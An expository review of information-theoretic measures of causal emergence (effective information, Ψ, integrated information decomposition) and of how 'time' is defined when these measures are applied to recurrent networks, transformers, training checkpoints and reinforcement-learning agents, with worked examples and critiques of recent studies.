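# What counts as time when measures of causal emergence are applied to neural networks

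## What the measures require of time, and the orderings a network offers

Causal emergence occurs when a summary of a whole system carries causal or predictive information that the system's parts individually do not. The summary may be an average, a count, or a parity (whether the number of parts that are "on" is even or odd). The idea belongs to an old philosophical debate about whether a whole can be more than the sum of its parts. Since about 2010, researchers have tried to measure it, mostly with information theory, the mathematics of how much can be learned about one quantity from another. They have applied their measures to brain recordings, simulated flocks of birds and, more recently, artificial neural networks.

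All of these measures compare a system's present state with a later one. In brains and flocks, the states follow a single order in time. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, compared electrode recordings from a macaque's cortex with recordings 8 milliseconds later, and a simulated flock with the same flock after its next update. A transformer, the kind of network inside most language models, has no single order of this kind. Its layers act on an input one after another, it produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and training changes its weights step by step. An analyst can use any of these orderings as time in a formula. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, who follow parts of language models from token to token, remark that transformers permit several temporal readings. Whether a given reading makes sense depends on the assumptions behind the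 formulas.

### The measures

Mutual information underlies them all. For two quantities X and Y it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero when X and Y are independent and grows as knowledge of one narrows down the other. Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits, natural logarithms in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For two jointly Gaussian variables with correlation ρ the formula reduces to −½ ln(1 − ρ²). Mutual information has no direction: I(X;Y) equals I(Y;X), and nothing in the formula marks one variable as the earlier. Time comes in only because the analyst puts a present state in one slot and a later state in the other.

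Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed in 2013 a theory of causal emergence that rests on effective information (EI). Varley and Hoel (2021), in *Emergence as the conversion of information*, describe EI as the mutual information between a system's state and its next state after an experimenter has set the first to maximum entropy, so that every state is equally likely. Suppose the system has N states. Write T(i) for the probabilities of the next state when the system starts in state i, and T̄ for the average of these distributions over all i. Then

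EI = (1/N) Σ D( T(i) ‖ T̄ ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. EI is high when each state leads reliably to a successor of its own. It is low when transitions are noisy or when many states lead to the same place. The experimenter's random setting shares no common cause with anything else in the system, so any correlation between the setting and the next state must be an effect of the setting.

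On Hoel's account, a system shows causal emergence when a coarse-grained description of it has a higher EI than the detailed one. Suppose a system has eight states, seven of which jump at random among themselves while the eighth always returns to itself. The EI of this description is 0.54 bits. Grouping the seven together leaves two macro-states, each of which always returns to itself, so the EI rises to 1 bit. The whole gain comes from the probabilities each description assigns to its states. If the eight original states stay equally likely after grouping, the macro-states have probabilities 7/8 and 1/8, and the mutual information remains 0.54 bits. It cannot rise, because a macro-state never carries more information about the next macro-state than the full state carries about the next full state. As Rosas and colleagues point out, Hoel's comparison can exceed this limit only because it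 gives each level its own maximum-entropy distribution.

Rosas and colleagues compare a whole with its parts instead of a coarse description with a fine one. Let X_t = (X¹_t, …, Xⁿ_t) be the state of n parts at time t, and let V_t be a macro-variable. They require V_t to be supervenient, meaning that once X_t is known, V_t adds no information about the system's state at any other time. Any exact function of X_t meets this requirement. A supervenient V_t is causally emergent if it carries information about a later state X_t′ that no single part carries on its own. A stricter version, of order k, requires that no group of k or fewer parts carries that information. The definition needs two distinct times. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) explains that supervenience is a relation at one instant while emergence is predictive power across time, so a feature that the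 parts fully determine can still predict something that no single part predicts.

To make "on its own" exact, the theory uses partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010. It divides the information that two sources carry about a target into what both carry (redundancy), what only one carries (unique information) and what only the pair carries (synergy). Mediano and colleagues illustrate it with eyesight: colour survives when one closes either eye and is redundant, while stereoscopic depth needs both eyes and is synergistic. Shannon's theory supplies three equations for these four quantities, so the analyst has to add a rule. A common one is minimum mutual information (MMI), which sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single-source terms:

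Red(X¹,X²;Y) = min{ I(X¹;Y), I(X²;Y) }.

Rosas and colleagues prove that a system can host a causally emergent feature if and only if its parts carry synergy about their joint future. For large systems that synergy is very hard to estimate, and they offer a practical criterion in its place:

Ψ = I(V_t ; V_t′) − Σ_j I(X^j_t ; V_t′).

Ψ is the information the macro-variable carries about its own later value, minus the sum of the information each part carries about that value. A positive Ψ is sufficient for emergence under any decomposition rule that meets a short list of conditions, but a negative Ψ is inconclusive, because the sum subtracts redundant information once for every part that carries it. If ten units are copies of one another, each predicts the later value of their average as well as the average itself does, so Ψ is minus nine times the information one unit carries. *Improved estimators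 of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) offers versions of Ψ that correct for this.

Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) splits up the later state as well as the earlier one. It starts from the time-delayed mutual information,

TDMI = I( X¹_t, X²_t ; X¹_t+1, X²_t+1 ),

which is everything that the joint present of two parts reveals about their joint next state. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, divide it into 16 atoms. Each atom pairs one of the four modes at the earlier moment (redundant, unique to part 1, unique to part 2, synergistic) with one of the four at the later. Un¹→Un² is information that moves from part 1 to part 2, a transfer. Un¹→Un¹ stays where it was, which counts as storage. Syn→Un¹ starts out in the pair jointly and ends up in one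 part, a case of what they call downward causation. Syn→Syn is information that only the pair holds, before and after. Rosas and colleagues call this last case causal decoupling and describe a feature that has it in pure form as a "statistical ghost". Fifteen equations constrain the 16 atoms, so one more rule is necessary, and the MMI version sets the doubly redundant atom Red→Red to the smallest of the four values I(X^i_t ; X^j_t+1).

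The finer division separates systems that cruder measures confuse. Integrated information, in its simple "whole-minus-sum" version, is

Φ_WMS = I(X_t ; X_t+1) − Σ_i I(X^i_t ; X^i_t+1),

the information that goes missing when one follows each part separately. Mediano and colleagues compute it for three pairs of random bits. In the first pair, one bit copies the other's earlier value. In another, one bit takes on the parity of both. In the last, the pair changes at random but keeps its parity. Φ_WMS is 1 bit every time. ΦID is what tells them apart, since the single bit sits in Un¹→Un² for the copy, in Syn→Un¹ for the parity gate and in Syn→Syn for the preserved parity. They also show that Φ_WMS subtracts Red→Red once too often and can therefore turn negative, and they define a revised measure, Φ_R, that adds it back.

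EI is defined by interventions, but Ψ and ΦID are calculated from a joint distribution of present and later states, so what they mean depends on how the analyst obtained that distribution. If the analyst only watched the system run, the result is causal only in Granger's sense, which is that one series helps to predict another. If the analyst set the earlier states, and some further conditions hold, Mediano and colleagues allow a causal reading in Judea Pearl's sense, which is that manipulating the cause changes the effect. The two readings coincide when the record contains every relevant variable.

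### What the formulas assume about time

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* that Hoel's and Rosas's theories are both based on Markovian dynamics, in which variables at one step act on variables at the next, rather than on causal graphs, which need not include time. Using Markovian dynamics involves several assumptions, and the measures do not all depend on the same ones.

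One requirement is that the earlier and later variables be the same. Mutual information itself does not impose this, since one can compute it between rainfall and the price of wheat. But Ψ contains V at both moments, so the analyst must be able to compute the same V at each. The parts enter Ψ only at the earlier moment and need not exist at the later one. ΦID and Φ_WMS are stricter, because part 1 at the later moment must be the same part as part 1 at the earlier one. Suppose two fair coins each keep the same face from one moment to the next. The TDMI is 2 bits, each coin accounts for 1 bit, and Φ_WMS is 0. If the coins' labels are swapped at the later moment only, neither coin predicts the one that now has its label. Φ_WMS rises to 2 bits, and what ΦID classed as storage becomes transfer, although the coins themselves have not changed. The formula for EI does not require the same states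 at both moments, since a table of transition probabilities can lead from one set of states to a different set. But Hoel's comparison of levels applies the same coarse-graining at both moments, so the set of states must be the same at each.

The present state should also contain everything in the past that helps predict the next state. In a system with longer memory, the TDMI misses information about the future that earlier states carry and the present one doesn't, which is why Mediano and colleagues restrict their definition to Markovian systems. Rosas and colleagues list the need for full observation and Markovian dynamics among the limits of their framework. How missing information affects Ψ depends on the macro-variable. If V is an exact function of the measured parts, supervenience holds automatically and a positive Ψ still shows synergy among those parts, but the causal interpretation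 is weaker because something unmeasured may drive both the parts and the later V. If V depends on something unmeasured, the criterion itself fails. In an extreme case that Rosas and colleagues describe, V is a series unrelated to the system but predictable from its own past. Its Ψ is positive because the parts predict none of it, so nothing is subtracted from its self-prediction. Their macaque data had a milder form of this problem, since the 64 electrodes miss much of the cortex, so they used as V the wrist position that a decoder computed from the electrodes at the same instant, rather than the animal's actual wrist position. For EI, a hidden variable with memory means that the same visible state leads to different successors depending on its history, so each row T(i) becomes an average over histories that the experimenter did not control.

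EI needs a fixed transition law because a changing law has a different EI at every step, leaving no single value for the system. For Ψ and ΦID, the need for a fixed law depends on how the data are sampled. In their study of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, Rosas and colleagues ran 50,000 independent simulations and took one pair of states from each, the start and the state 1,000 steps later. All pairs span the same interval, so the estimate would still be valid if the law changed along the way. For the flock, they replaced each value by its change since the previous step, which removes slow drift, and then pooled pairs from successive moments of runs of 5,000 steps. This pooling assumes stationarity, meaning that the joint distribution of now and next is the same throughout. A fixed law is necessary for stationarity but not sufficient. Drift can inflate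 the estimate. For example, a unit might draw a new value at every step with no memory, with unit variance around a mean of +1 in the first half of the record and −1 in the second. Pooled over the record, successive values would correlate at 0.5, and a Gaussian estimator would give 0.14 nats of persistence that no step of the process contains.

In its original form, EI uses a lag of one step in a chain that is discrete in time and in its states, a restriction that *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* sets out to relax. Ψ and the TDMI can be computed at any lag, and no theory determines which is right. Rosas and colleagues used 1,000 steps for the Game of Life because the grid had settled by then, and in the macaque they found Ψ above zero at lags from 8 milliseconds to about 0.2 seconds. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should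 be grounded in information decomposition*, say that the theory does not fix the timescale, the parts, the target or the redundancy rule. They ask authors to state the lag and to report at least one alternative.

Finally, each measure needs a distribution over states. EI uses the uniform distribution, and Rosas and colleagues object that this may give weight to transitions that the system never makes. Ordinary mutual information, when computed on observed states, ignores transitions from states the system doesn't visit. Varley and Hoel compute it on the distribution into which a system settles, and they note that it is zero for a system that settles into a single state, because nothing about the future is then uncertain. EI for the same system can be well above zero. A measure on observed states therefore reflects both the system and whatever drove it through those states. For a trained network,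 the result depends on the choice of inputs, and it is exactly zero for a deterministic network run on one fixed input.

### Two small systems

The parity example comes from Rosas and colleagues. A system consists of n bits, with n at least 2, and starts in a random configuration. At every step it draws an entirely new string of bits. With probability γ the new string has the same parity as the old one, and otherwise it has the opposite parity. Set γ to 0.9 and let V be the parity. No bit predicts anything about the next state, not even about itself, so the sum in Ψ is zero. The parity predicts itself with

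I(V_t ; V_t+1) = 1 − H(0.9) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits,

where H(0.9) is the entropy of a coin that lands on one side nine times in ten. So Ψ is 0.53 bits. The TDMI is also 0.53 bits, which means that the parity accounts for everything that passes from one state to the next, and for n = 2 ΦID places all of it in Syn→Syn. By Hoel's criterion, on the other hand, the example shows no emergence. The EI of the full state is 0.53 bits, the EI of the parity is 0.53 bits, and the macro level gains nothing.

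The other system has no interaction in it at all. Two units each keep 0.9 of their value at every step and receive fresh Gaussian noise of their own, scaled so that their variance stays at 1. Neither influences the other, and their noises are independent. Let V be their sum. The sum inherits the autocorrelation of 0.9, so it predicts itself with −½ ln(1 − 0.81) = 0.83 nats. Each unit correlates with the next value of the sum at 0.9/√2, or 0.64, which is worth 0.26 nats. Hence

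Ψ = 0.83 − 0.52 = 0.31 nats,

and by the practical criterion the sum of two unconnected units is causally emergent.

The example breaks none of the theory's conditions. The sum is an exact function of the present state, the system is Markovian, fully observed and stationary, and the transition law is fixed. The proof in Rosas and colleagues goes through line by line:

Ψ ≤ I(X_t ; V_t′) − Σ_j I(X^j_t ; V_t′) ≤ Syn(X_t ; V_t′) ≤ Syn(X_t ; X_t′).

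The first inequality holds because V_t cannot predict more than the full state it comes from (here it predicts exactly as much). The second is a condition the theory places on any admissible decomposition, that synergy must be at least the whole minus the sum of the parts. The third is another such condition, that the parts cannot have more synergy about a function of the future state than about the future state itself. Together, the inequalities mean that any admissible decomposition must assign at least 0.31 nats of synergy to two unrelated units.

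The synergy comes from the target. When only X¹ is known, the contribution of X² to the next sum is noise, and X¹ removes 0.26 nats of uncertainty. Once X¹ is known, only that noise remains to be explained, and X² removes a further 0.57 nats. Together the units remove more uncertainty than the sum of what each removes alone, because each accounts for what is noise when only the other is known. Persistent units and a macro-variable that mixes them are enough to produce this effect. With ten such units Ψ rises to 0.41 nats, and it approaches 0.43 as their number grows. Ψ is also larger for slower units, at 1.29 nats for two units with an autocorrelation of 0.99.

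At a lag of ℓ steps, each unit's autocorrelation is ρ = 0.9^ℓ, and the criterion is Ψ = ½ ln[1 + ρ⁴/(4(1 − ρ²))]. Ψ is positive at every lag but shrinks quickly as the lag grows.

| Lag (steps) | Sum predicts itself (nats) | Both units, added (nats) | Ψ, persistence (nats) | Ψ, parity example (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
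| 10 | 0.065 | 0.063 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

A longer lag is a sensible precaution against mere persistence, but it doesn't test for it, because the parity signal also fades at longer lags. The table shows that a single value of Ψ, measured at the shortest available lag from units that change slowly, is weak evidence that the units do anything together.

ΦID with the MMI rule gives even stranger results for the persistent pair. Neither unit predicts the other, so Red→Red is zero, and Un¹→Un¹ and Un²→Un² are 0.83 nats each, as expected. But the rule also assigns the units 0.83 nats of redundancy about their joint future, because each provides the same amount of information about it, even though the information is different. Riedl and Rosas note that MMI can assign redundancy to uncorrelated sources. This error carries over to other atoms. Red→Syn and Syn→Red become 0.83 nats each, four atoms that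 link unique and synergistic information become −0.83 nats each, and Syn→Syn becomes 1.66 nats, as large as the entire TDMI. Φ_WMS and Φ_R are both exactly zero for the same pair. An analyst who reads Syn→Syn as a sign of cooperation would rank two unconnected, slowly changing units very high, while one who uses Φ_R would rank them at the bottom.

The result also depends on what counts as a part. We can instead describe the same system by the sum and the difference of the two units, which are as independent of each other as the units are. The macro-variable is then one of the parts, and Ψ is 0.83 − 0.83 − 0 = 0. Mediano and colleagues consider this dependence appropriate for a theory about wholes and parts, since changing the parts should change the answer. That defence is fair when the parts are birds, but weaker when the choice between single units and combinations of units is a matter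 of convenience, as it often is in a neural network.

Researchers can account for persistence by comparing Ψ with a shuffled baseline. In the macaque study, Rosas and colleagues repeated the whole analysis, including the training of the decoder, with the wrist positions shuffled in time. This produced a V with the autocorrelation of the brain signal but no relation to the movement, and its Ψ was significantly lower than the true one. The excess over this baseline is stronger evidence than a positive Ψ alone. For the two unconnected units, a suitable baseline would shift one unit's record in time relative to the other's. This preserves each unit's persistence but removes any link between them. Ψ is again 0.31 nats, so the original value is not evidence of interaction. Scrambling every time point separately would instead bring all the terms to zero, and the original 0.31 nats would wrongly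 appear significant. Riedl and Rosas therefore recommend shuffling whole blocks of a time series, which preserves short-range persistence. They add that a positive Ψ whose subtracted sum is near zero reflects the macro-variable and not synergy. That warning suits cases in which V may not depend on the measured parts at all, but it cannot be a general rule, because the parity example has a sum of exactly zero and contains only synergy.

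### The orderings in a network

An artificial neural network consists of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. Because the network is stored in a computer's memory, an experimenter can in principle read and overwrite every activation, a degree of access that neuroscientists rarely have to a brain. The difficulty lies instead in choosing what should count as time.

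A recurrent network feeds its own activations back into itself. Its state h follows a rule such as

h_t+1 = f( W h_t + U x_t+1 ),

with the same weights W and U at every step and a new input x each time. Of all networks it comes closest to the flock, with the same units and the same rule throughout. The input is the complication. If successive inputs depend on one another, h_t alone need not be a complete state, and persistence in the inputs will show up as persistence in the units.

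In a feedforward network, activations pass once through a stack of layers, from input to output. This is called a forward pass, and a layer's position in the stack is its depth. One can treat one layer as "now" and the following layer as "next". A layer's activations form a complete state if no connection skips over that layer. But each layer has its own weights, so the transition law changes at each step. Layers also often have different numbers of units, so a unit in one layer may have no counterpart in the next.

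A transformer is a feedforward network with a particular design. It turns each token of a text into a list of numbers, a vector, and carries one such vector per token position up through the layers. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes a change and adds it:

new vector = old vector + what the layer computes.

This running total is the residual stream. It has the same width at every depth, so a given coordinate, such as the fifth, exists at every depth, and to that extent the variables stay the same. Because each layer adds its output to the total, each coordinate also keeps its old value except where a layer changes it. This is the same kind of persistence that gave the two unconnected units their positive Ψ.

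Each layer has several attention heads, through which positions exchange information. A head computes three short vectors for each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares each position's query with the keys of that position and, in a typical language model, all earlier ones. It then averages the corresponding values, giving the most weight to the best matches, and adds the result to the residual stream. Another block in each layer then processes each position separately. Riedl and Rosas note that a "part" of a language model could mean a neuron (a single unit), a head, a layer, or an expert (one of several alternative blocks from which some models select for each token).

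In each generation step, a language model runs one forward pass to produce a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and appends it to the text. The keys and values of earlier positions do not change as the text grows, so the software caches them instead of recomputing them. The weights and the identity of each head stay the same across generation steps, which suits Ψ and ΦID well. However, the complete state is the cache together with the newest token, or equivalently the whole text so far, and it grows with each step. The activations of the latest pass, which an analyst would normally record, are only part of this state, and earlier passes influence the next one through the cache without going through those activations.

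Training supplies a different kind of ordering, in which the network itself changes. A training step updates the weights to reduce the network's error on a batch of examples, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. A complete state would include the weights, the running averages that most training algorithms keep of past updates, and the position in the stream of training data. The update law often changes too, since engineers usually vary the size of the updates over a run. Checkpoints may be thousands of updates apart, in which case the analyst has to use a long lag. One training run gives only one trajectory, so a distribution over states has to come from many runs or from assuming that different stretches of a single run are alike.

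## Recurrent networks and acting agents, which have time steps of their own

A recurrent network produces its states in a fixed order, so the analyst doesn't have to choose which state counts as "now" and which as "next". An agent that acts in a simulated world also has time steps, because the simulation advances one step for every action. If Ψ and related measures suit any artificial network, they should suit these. The analyst still has to decide how far apart the steps should be, and has to deal with external inputs that drive the network and with hundreds of units that share information.

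### Predicting chaos through a bottleneck

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict the next value of a time series. The series came from six three-variable systems. The network learned from three of them (the Lorenz, Rössler and Sprott B attractors) and never saw the other three (Chen, Sprott A and a Lissajous curve) during training. The Lissajous curve is periodic, and the other five systems are chaotic, which means that trajectories starting very close together soon diverge. The researchers used a random orthogonal matrix to spread each three-dimensional trajectory over ten input channels, and added some noise. Each new matrix mixes the three variables differently, so a network that has memorised what each channel does will fail when the matrix changes.

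The input feeds a reservoir, a recurrent network whose random weights stay fixed. Its 500 activations, written together as s, follow the rule

s_t+1 = (1 − a) s_t + a tanh(W s_t + U x_t+1 + c),

where x is the input, c is a constant bias, and the leak rate a sets how much of its old state each unit gives up at every step. A linear bottleneck reduces the 500 activations to a few numbers, from which a linear readout predicts the next input. Training adjusts the bottleneck over 100 epochs, or rounds of training.

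To calculate Ψ, Rajpal and Goodman treat the 500 reservoir units as the parts and use a lag of one step. The macro-variable V consists of the bottleneck's first three principal components, the three directions in which its activity varies most. V is supervenient because it is an exact function of the reservoir's state. Since that function is linear and their Gaussian estimates detect only linear dependence, the calculation cannot detect synergy of the parity kind. It can detect the kind that arises when a macro-variable adds up many units, which even unconnected units produce if they change slowly.

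While the prediction error falls steadily, Ψ falls at first and then climbs to its highest value late in training. Ψ ends higher on harder versions of the task. Rajpal and Goodman describe the early phase as memorisation and the later one as generalisation, and they liken the change to grokking, in which a network begins to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. The comparison is loose, because in their follow-up study the error on unseen data also falls steadily, with no delayed drop.

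Rajpal and Goodman find that a network without a bottleneck fits its training data but fails on new rotations and on the held-out systems. With a bottleneck, the errors on these two tests are about equal, and they are smallest when the bottleneck has ten units, the same as the number of input channels. This shows the value of a bottleneck, whatever its Ψ. To connect Ψ with performance, they split it into its two terms and regressed the prediction error on both, pooling the training and held-out systems. Networks whose V predicts itself well have lower errors. Better prediction of V by single units also goes with lower error when considered alone, but it goes with higher error when the regression holds V's prediction of itself constant.

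A network that predicts well will almost inevitably have a V that predicts its own next value, because training pushes V to carry information about the next input, and the next V comes from a reservoir that has just received that input. The result for self-prediction is therefore less informative than the result for single units, which suggests that, among networks with an equally predictable V, those that spread the information over many units do better. Rajpal and Goodman leave open whether generalisation requires emergence.

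### Steps inside the measure, epochs along the plot

The curve of Ψ over training involves two orderings. In the formula for Ψ, "now" and "next" are successive steps of the reservoir, run with the bottleneck as it stood at one epoch. All the pairs of states from that epoch yield a single value, and these values are then plotted in order of epoch. Shuffling the steps would change the values themselves, whereas shuffling the epochs would change only the order in which they are plotted.

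The transition law has to be fixed only within each run, and it is, so training does not violate this requirement. The curve cannot show that the network's state at epoch 10 predicts its state at epoch 40, because no pair of states in the calculation spans two epochs.

The reservoir's weights are fixed and its inputs come from the same systems throughout training, so its 500 units behave at the last epoch as they did at the first. The synergy they have about their joint future, which Rosas and colleagues treat as the system's capacity for emergence, is therefore constant. Training changes only the combination of units that V reads out, so the curve rises as training searches for a better macro-variable of the same reservoir.

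The comparison with rats has the same structure, with Ψ calculated over 500-millisecond bins and plotted against training sessions. Rajpal and Goodman used published recordings from eight rats that learned, over eight sessions, to alternate between the arms of a W-shaped maze. For each session, they trained a small network with a linear bottleneck to predict the rat's position and velocity in the next bin from the firing rates of neurons in one region, either area CA1 of the hippocampus or the medial prefrontal cortex. In both regions, the bottleneck's Ψ falls and then rises across sessions, and its estimated minimum comes before that of the decoding error.

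The rat results match the reservoir's only partly, because the rats' decoding error rises again in the last sessions, while the reservoir's error keeps falling as Ψ rises. The estimated minima come from parabolas fitted to eight sessions. Rajpal and Goodman left out all moments when the rat moved at less than 4 centimetres per second. Unless they paired the bins before removing those moments, some "next" bins come after a pause.

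### Negative values in large networks

With hundreds of units, Ψ is usually negative, and so inconclusive, because it subtracts shared information repeatedly. In *Invariance before structure*, a follow-up from November, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) report that Ψ stays below zero throughout training in the same 500-unit architecture. They therefore interpret only relative changes in Ψ, and in the July study they state that a more positive value indicates more emergence.

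Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025), in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, give a reason to doubt this. They calculated Ψ for a chain of random walkers joined by springs, with the centre of mass as V. Ψ is positive even without springs, and stronger springs lower it. The forces between the walkers cancel out in the centre of mass, so its present state predicts its future state equally well at any spring strength. But each walker predicts the future centre of mass better when the springs are stronger, which increases the amount subtracted in Ψ. Liardi and colleagues conclude that a positive sign can indicate emergence, or at least autonomous behaviour, but that the size of Ψ does not measure how much of it there is. If they are right, a change from one negative value to a less negative one cannot be interpreted without other evidence.

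Correcting for shared information doesn't settle the matter, because the correction can change which system scores highest. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* compares simulated flocks of ten birds:

| Flock | Ψ, uncorrected | Ψ after adding back what all ten birds share |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid, circling together | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Loosely coordinated | 0.63 | 0.78 |

With the full correction, which also adds back what smaller groups share, the rigid flock scores higher than the loose one instead of lower. In real schools of ten fish, the first-order correction raises Ψ from −0.01 to 0.98.

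These corrections work well for ten similar animals, but they may do little in a large network. The MMI rule sets the information a group shares equal to that of its least informative member. Let I₁ and I₂ be the smallest and second-smallest amounts of information that any of n units carries about V's next value. The first-order correction is then (n − 1)I₁, and the second-order correction is I₁ + (n − 2)I₂. Two nearly uninformative units among 500 are enough to reduce both to almost nothing. Rajpal and Goodman use a second-order correction, which they describe as adding back what pairs of units share, and they note that it does not account for redundancy among larger groups. In *Improved estimators*, however, the second order concerns groups of all units but one, which are pairs only in a system of three.

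Their controls are stronger evidence than the values of Ψ. They trained 20 ensembles of networks on noise-free input, calculated Ψ separately for each sequence and averaged the results. Ψ reached its minimum by about epoch 10 and had made half of its later rise by about epoch 40. They also trained matched networks to predict a target that was either shuffled in time or taken from another sequence. In these networks Ψ also dipped, but it never recovered. The dip therefore does not depend on learning the task, while the recovery depends on a target whose order in time matches the input. The persistence of the reservoir units cannot by itself explain the difference, since the controls have it too.

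On the training sequences, Ψ gained about 115 nats more with the true target than in the controls. Nearly all of this gain, about 0.23 nats per unit, must come from the subtracted terms and their correction. Better self-prediction could not produce it, because each of V's three components would have to contribute about 38 nats, which under the Gaussian formula means reducing the unexplained share of its variance by a factor of about 10³³. Rajpal and Goodman take a rise in Ψ to mean that the representation predicts itself better and depends less on any single unit. The size of the gain mainly supports the claim about single units.

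In the November study, Rajpal and Goodman also conclude that, over the training epochs, the representation first becomes independent of the particular reservoir beneath it and only later acquires the temporal structure of the task. They measure this independence with Λ, which is higher the less the representation reveals about the reservoir's settings, such as its leak rate, and equals 1 when it reveals nothing detectable. Λ rises from about 0.78 to 0.96 and completes half of this change by about epoch 8, some 32 epochs before Ψ completes half of its rise. This comparison uses only the timing of the two curves, so it does not depend on whether the size of Ψ measures an amount of emergence.

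### The length of a step and the influence of the input

A reservoir has natural steps, but the researcher decides how much of the input's time each step covers. The six systems run at very different speeds. A trajectory's correlation with its own later values falls below 1/e (about 0.37) after 0.096 time units in the Chen system and after 1.188 in Sprott B. Rajpal and Goodman therefore thinned each series so that a chosen number of samples, N_τ, fits into this interval. One step then covers about twelve times as much time in Sprott B as in Chen, but the same fraction of each system's interval, which makes the lags comparable across systems.

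However, N_τ also sets the difficulty of the task. With fewer samples, prediction is harder and the lag in Ψ is longer, so the higher Ψ on harder tasks could come partly from the lag. If correlations decay exponentially, successive samples correlate at 0.95 when N_τ is 20 and at 0.82 when it is 5. For 500 units that are exact copies of one another, with their average as V, this change raises Ψ from −587 to −277 nats without any learning. For two unconnected units, with their sum as V, it lowers Ψ from 0.57 to 0.15 nats. Sampling less often can therefore raise or lower Ψ, depending on how much information the units share.

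Rajpal and Goodman divide each curve by the absolute value of Ψ at the first epoch, which puts the curves on a common scale but makes them depend on their starting values. A network that goes from −400 to −300 nats gains 0.25 on this scale, while one that goes from −40 to −20 gains 0.5. In the November study they acknowledge that the trend of Ψ depends on temporal sampling. Liardi and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in integrated information. For two coupled walkers, integrated information increases with coupling strength at short lags but decreases with it at long lags.

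The input raises a different problem, because the reservoir's next state depends on both its present state and the next input, which comes from a system with its own trajectory. In an appendix to the November study, Rajpal and Goodman treat the input as noise and average over it. This gives a well-defined probability for each next state, but the input follows a smooth trajectory rather than being fresh noise at every step, and the reservoir retains traces of earlier inputs. If the reservoir's state identifies the current position on the attractor, it is nearly a complete state, because the attractor follows a deterministic rule. Even so, much of V's self-prediction comes from the attractor. Both terms of Ψ vary so much between attractors that Rajpal and Goodman, in the July study, divide them by the values for the true attractor before comparing networks.

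A closed loop avoids this problem. Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, fed 100-unit reservoirs 500 steps of a chaotic series and then let them run for 1,000 steps on their own forecasts. During those 1,000 steps, the reservoir's present state fully determines its next one by a fixed rule. The forecast was the macro-variable. An evolutionary algorithm selected reservoir settings over 3,000 generations, which correspond to Rajpal and Goodman's epochs. Ψ rose when the algorithm selected for low forecast error, and the error fell when it selected for high Ψ.

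Ψ was often positive in these smaller networks, so its sign could be informative. Tolle and colleagues sampled 4,000 reservoirs with random settings and tested them on six chaotic systems. On every system, the median reservoir succeeded in more than 80% of the forecasts for which its Ψ was positive. They also permuted the trained readout weights. In reservoirs evolved for high Ψ, Ψ was nearly always positive with the trained weights and never positive with the permuted ones. In the 2024 preprint, Tolle and colleagues take this as evidence that autocorrelation in the forecast does not explain the result, but they acknowledge that a hidden variable might improve both performance and Ψ. Rajpal and Goodman's network cannot yet run on its own forecasts, so it cannot be tested this way.

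### Agents and their environments

In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward. Each time step is one step of the environment, in which the agent's network turns an observation into 64 activations and uses them to choose an action. They used six environments, ranging from a pendulum that the agent must keep upright to Crafter, a survival game modelled on Minecraft. In each environment, they combined two learning algorithms with two architectures, one feedforward and one recurrent, and trained every combination ten times for a million steps. They froze the weights at 21 checkpoints per run and recorded ten test episodes at each checkpoint, for a total of 50,400 episodes.

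They used ΦID at a lag of one step. Because the decomposition is intractable for many parts, they split the 64 activations into two groups, averaged each group, and decomposed the information the two averages carry about their next values. Their measure of emergence adds up the atoms that begin in synergy, whether they end in a single part or in the whole. Averaging loses anything that cancels out within a group.

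To relate emergence to learning, they described each emergence curve by features such as its trend and number of peaks, and reduced these features to two dimensions. They calculated the cosine between the curve's overall direction of change and the direction associated with higher reward. It was 0.99 for the pendulum, 1.00 for a lunar lander, and 0.86, 0.35 and 0.49 for three walking bodies, but −0.95 for Crafter. For changes from one moment to the next, the cosine was close to zero in every case. Two random directions in a plane have an average absolute cosine of 0.64, which makes the large values less striking. The scores exceeded those of random projections, but standard measures of the network's activity, such as entropy and autocorrelation, scored about as well.

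It is also unclear whether these scores describe change within an episode or across training. Pigozzi and Levin define them over the steps of an episode but interpret them as a slow reorganisation during training. Testing that interpretation requires computing a score from episode steps at each checkpoint and then comparing the scores across checkpoints, because a trend within episodes would not be evidence of a trend across training.

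Pigozzi and Levin's other main test was whether emergence in the first fifth of training predicts the final reward. It predicted reward better than any single standard measure in all six environments. Compared with all the standard measures combined, it did worse in four environments, equally well in one and better in one. Adding it to them improved the prediction in three environments, so it is at most a useful supplement. Each environment has 40 runs spread over four combinations of algorithm and architecture, so a measure could predict a run's reward just by indicating which combination produced it. They do not claim that emergence causes learning.

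Persistence is a concern here too, since simulated bodies move smoothly from step to step. Under the MMI rule, this measure would assign 0.83 nats to the two unconnected units from the earlier example. However, emergence correlated significantly with autocorrelation in at most 6% of runs in any environment, which is about what chance would produce at the 5% threshold. This counts against persistence as the main explanation.

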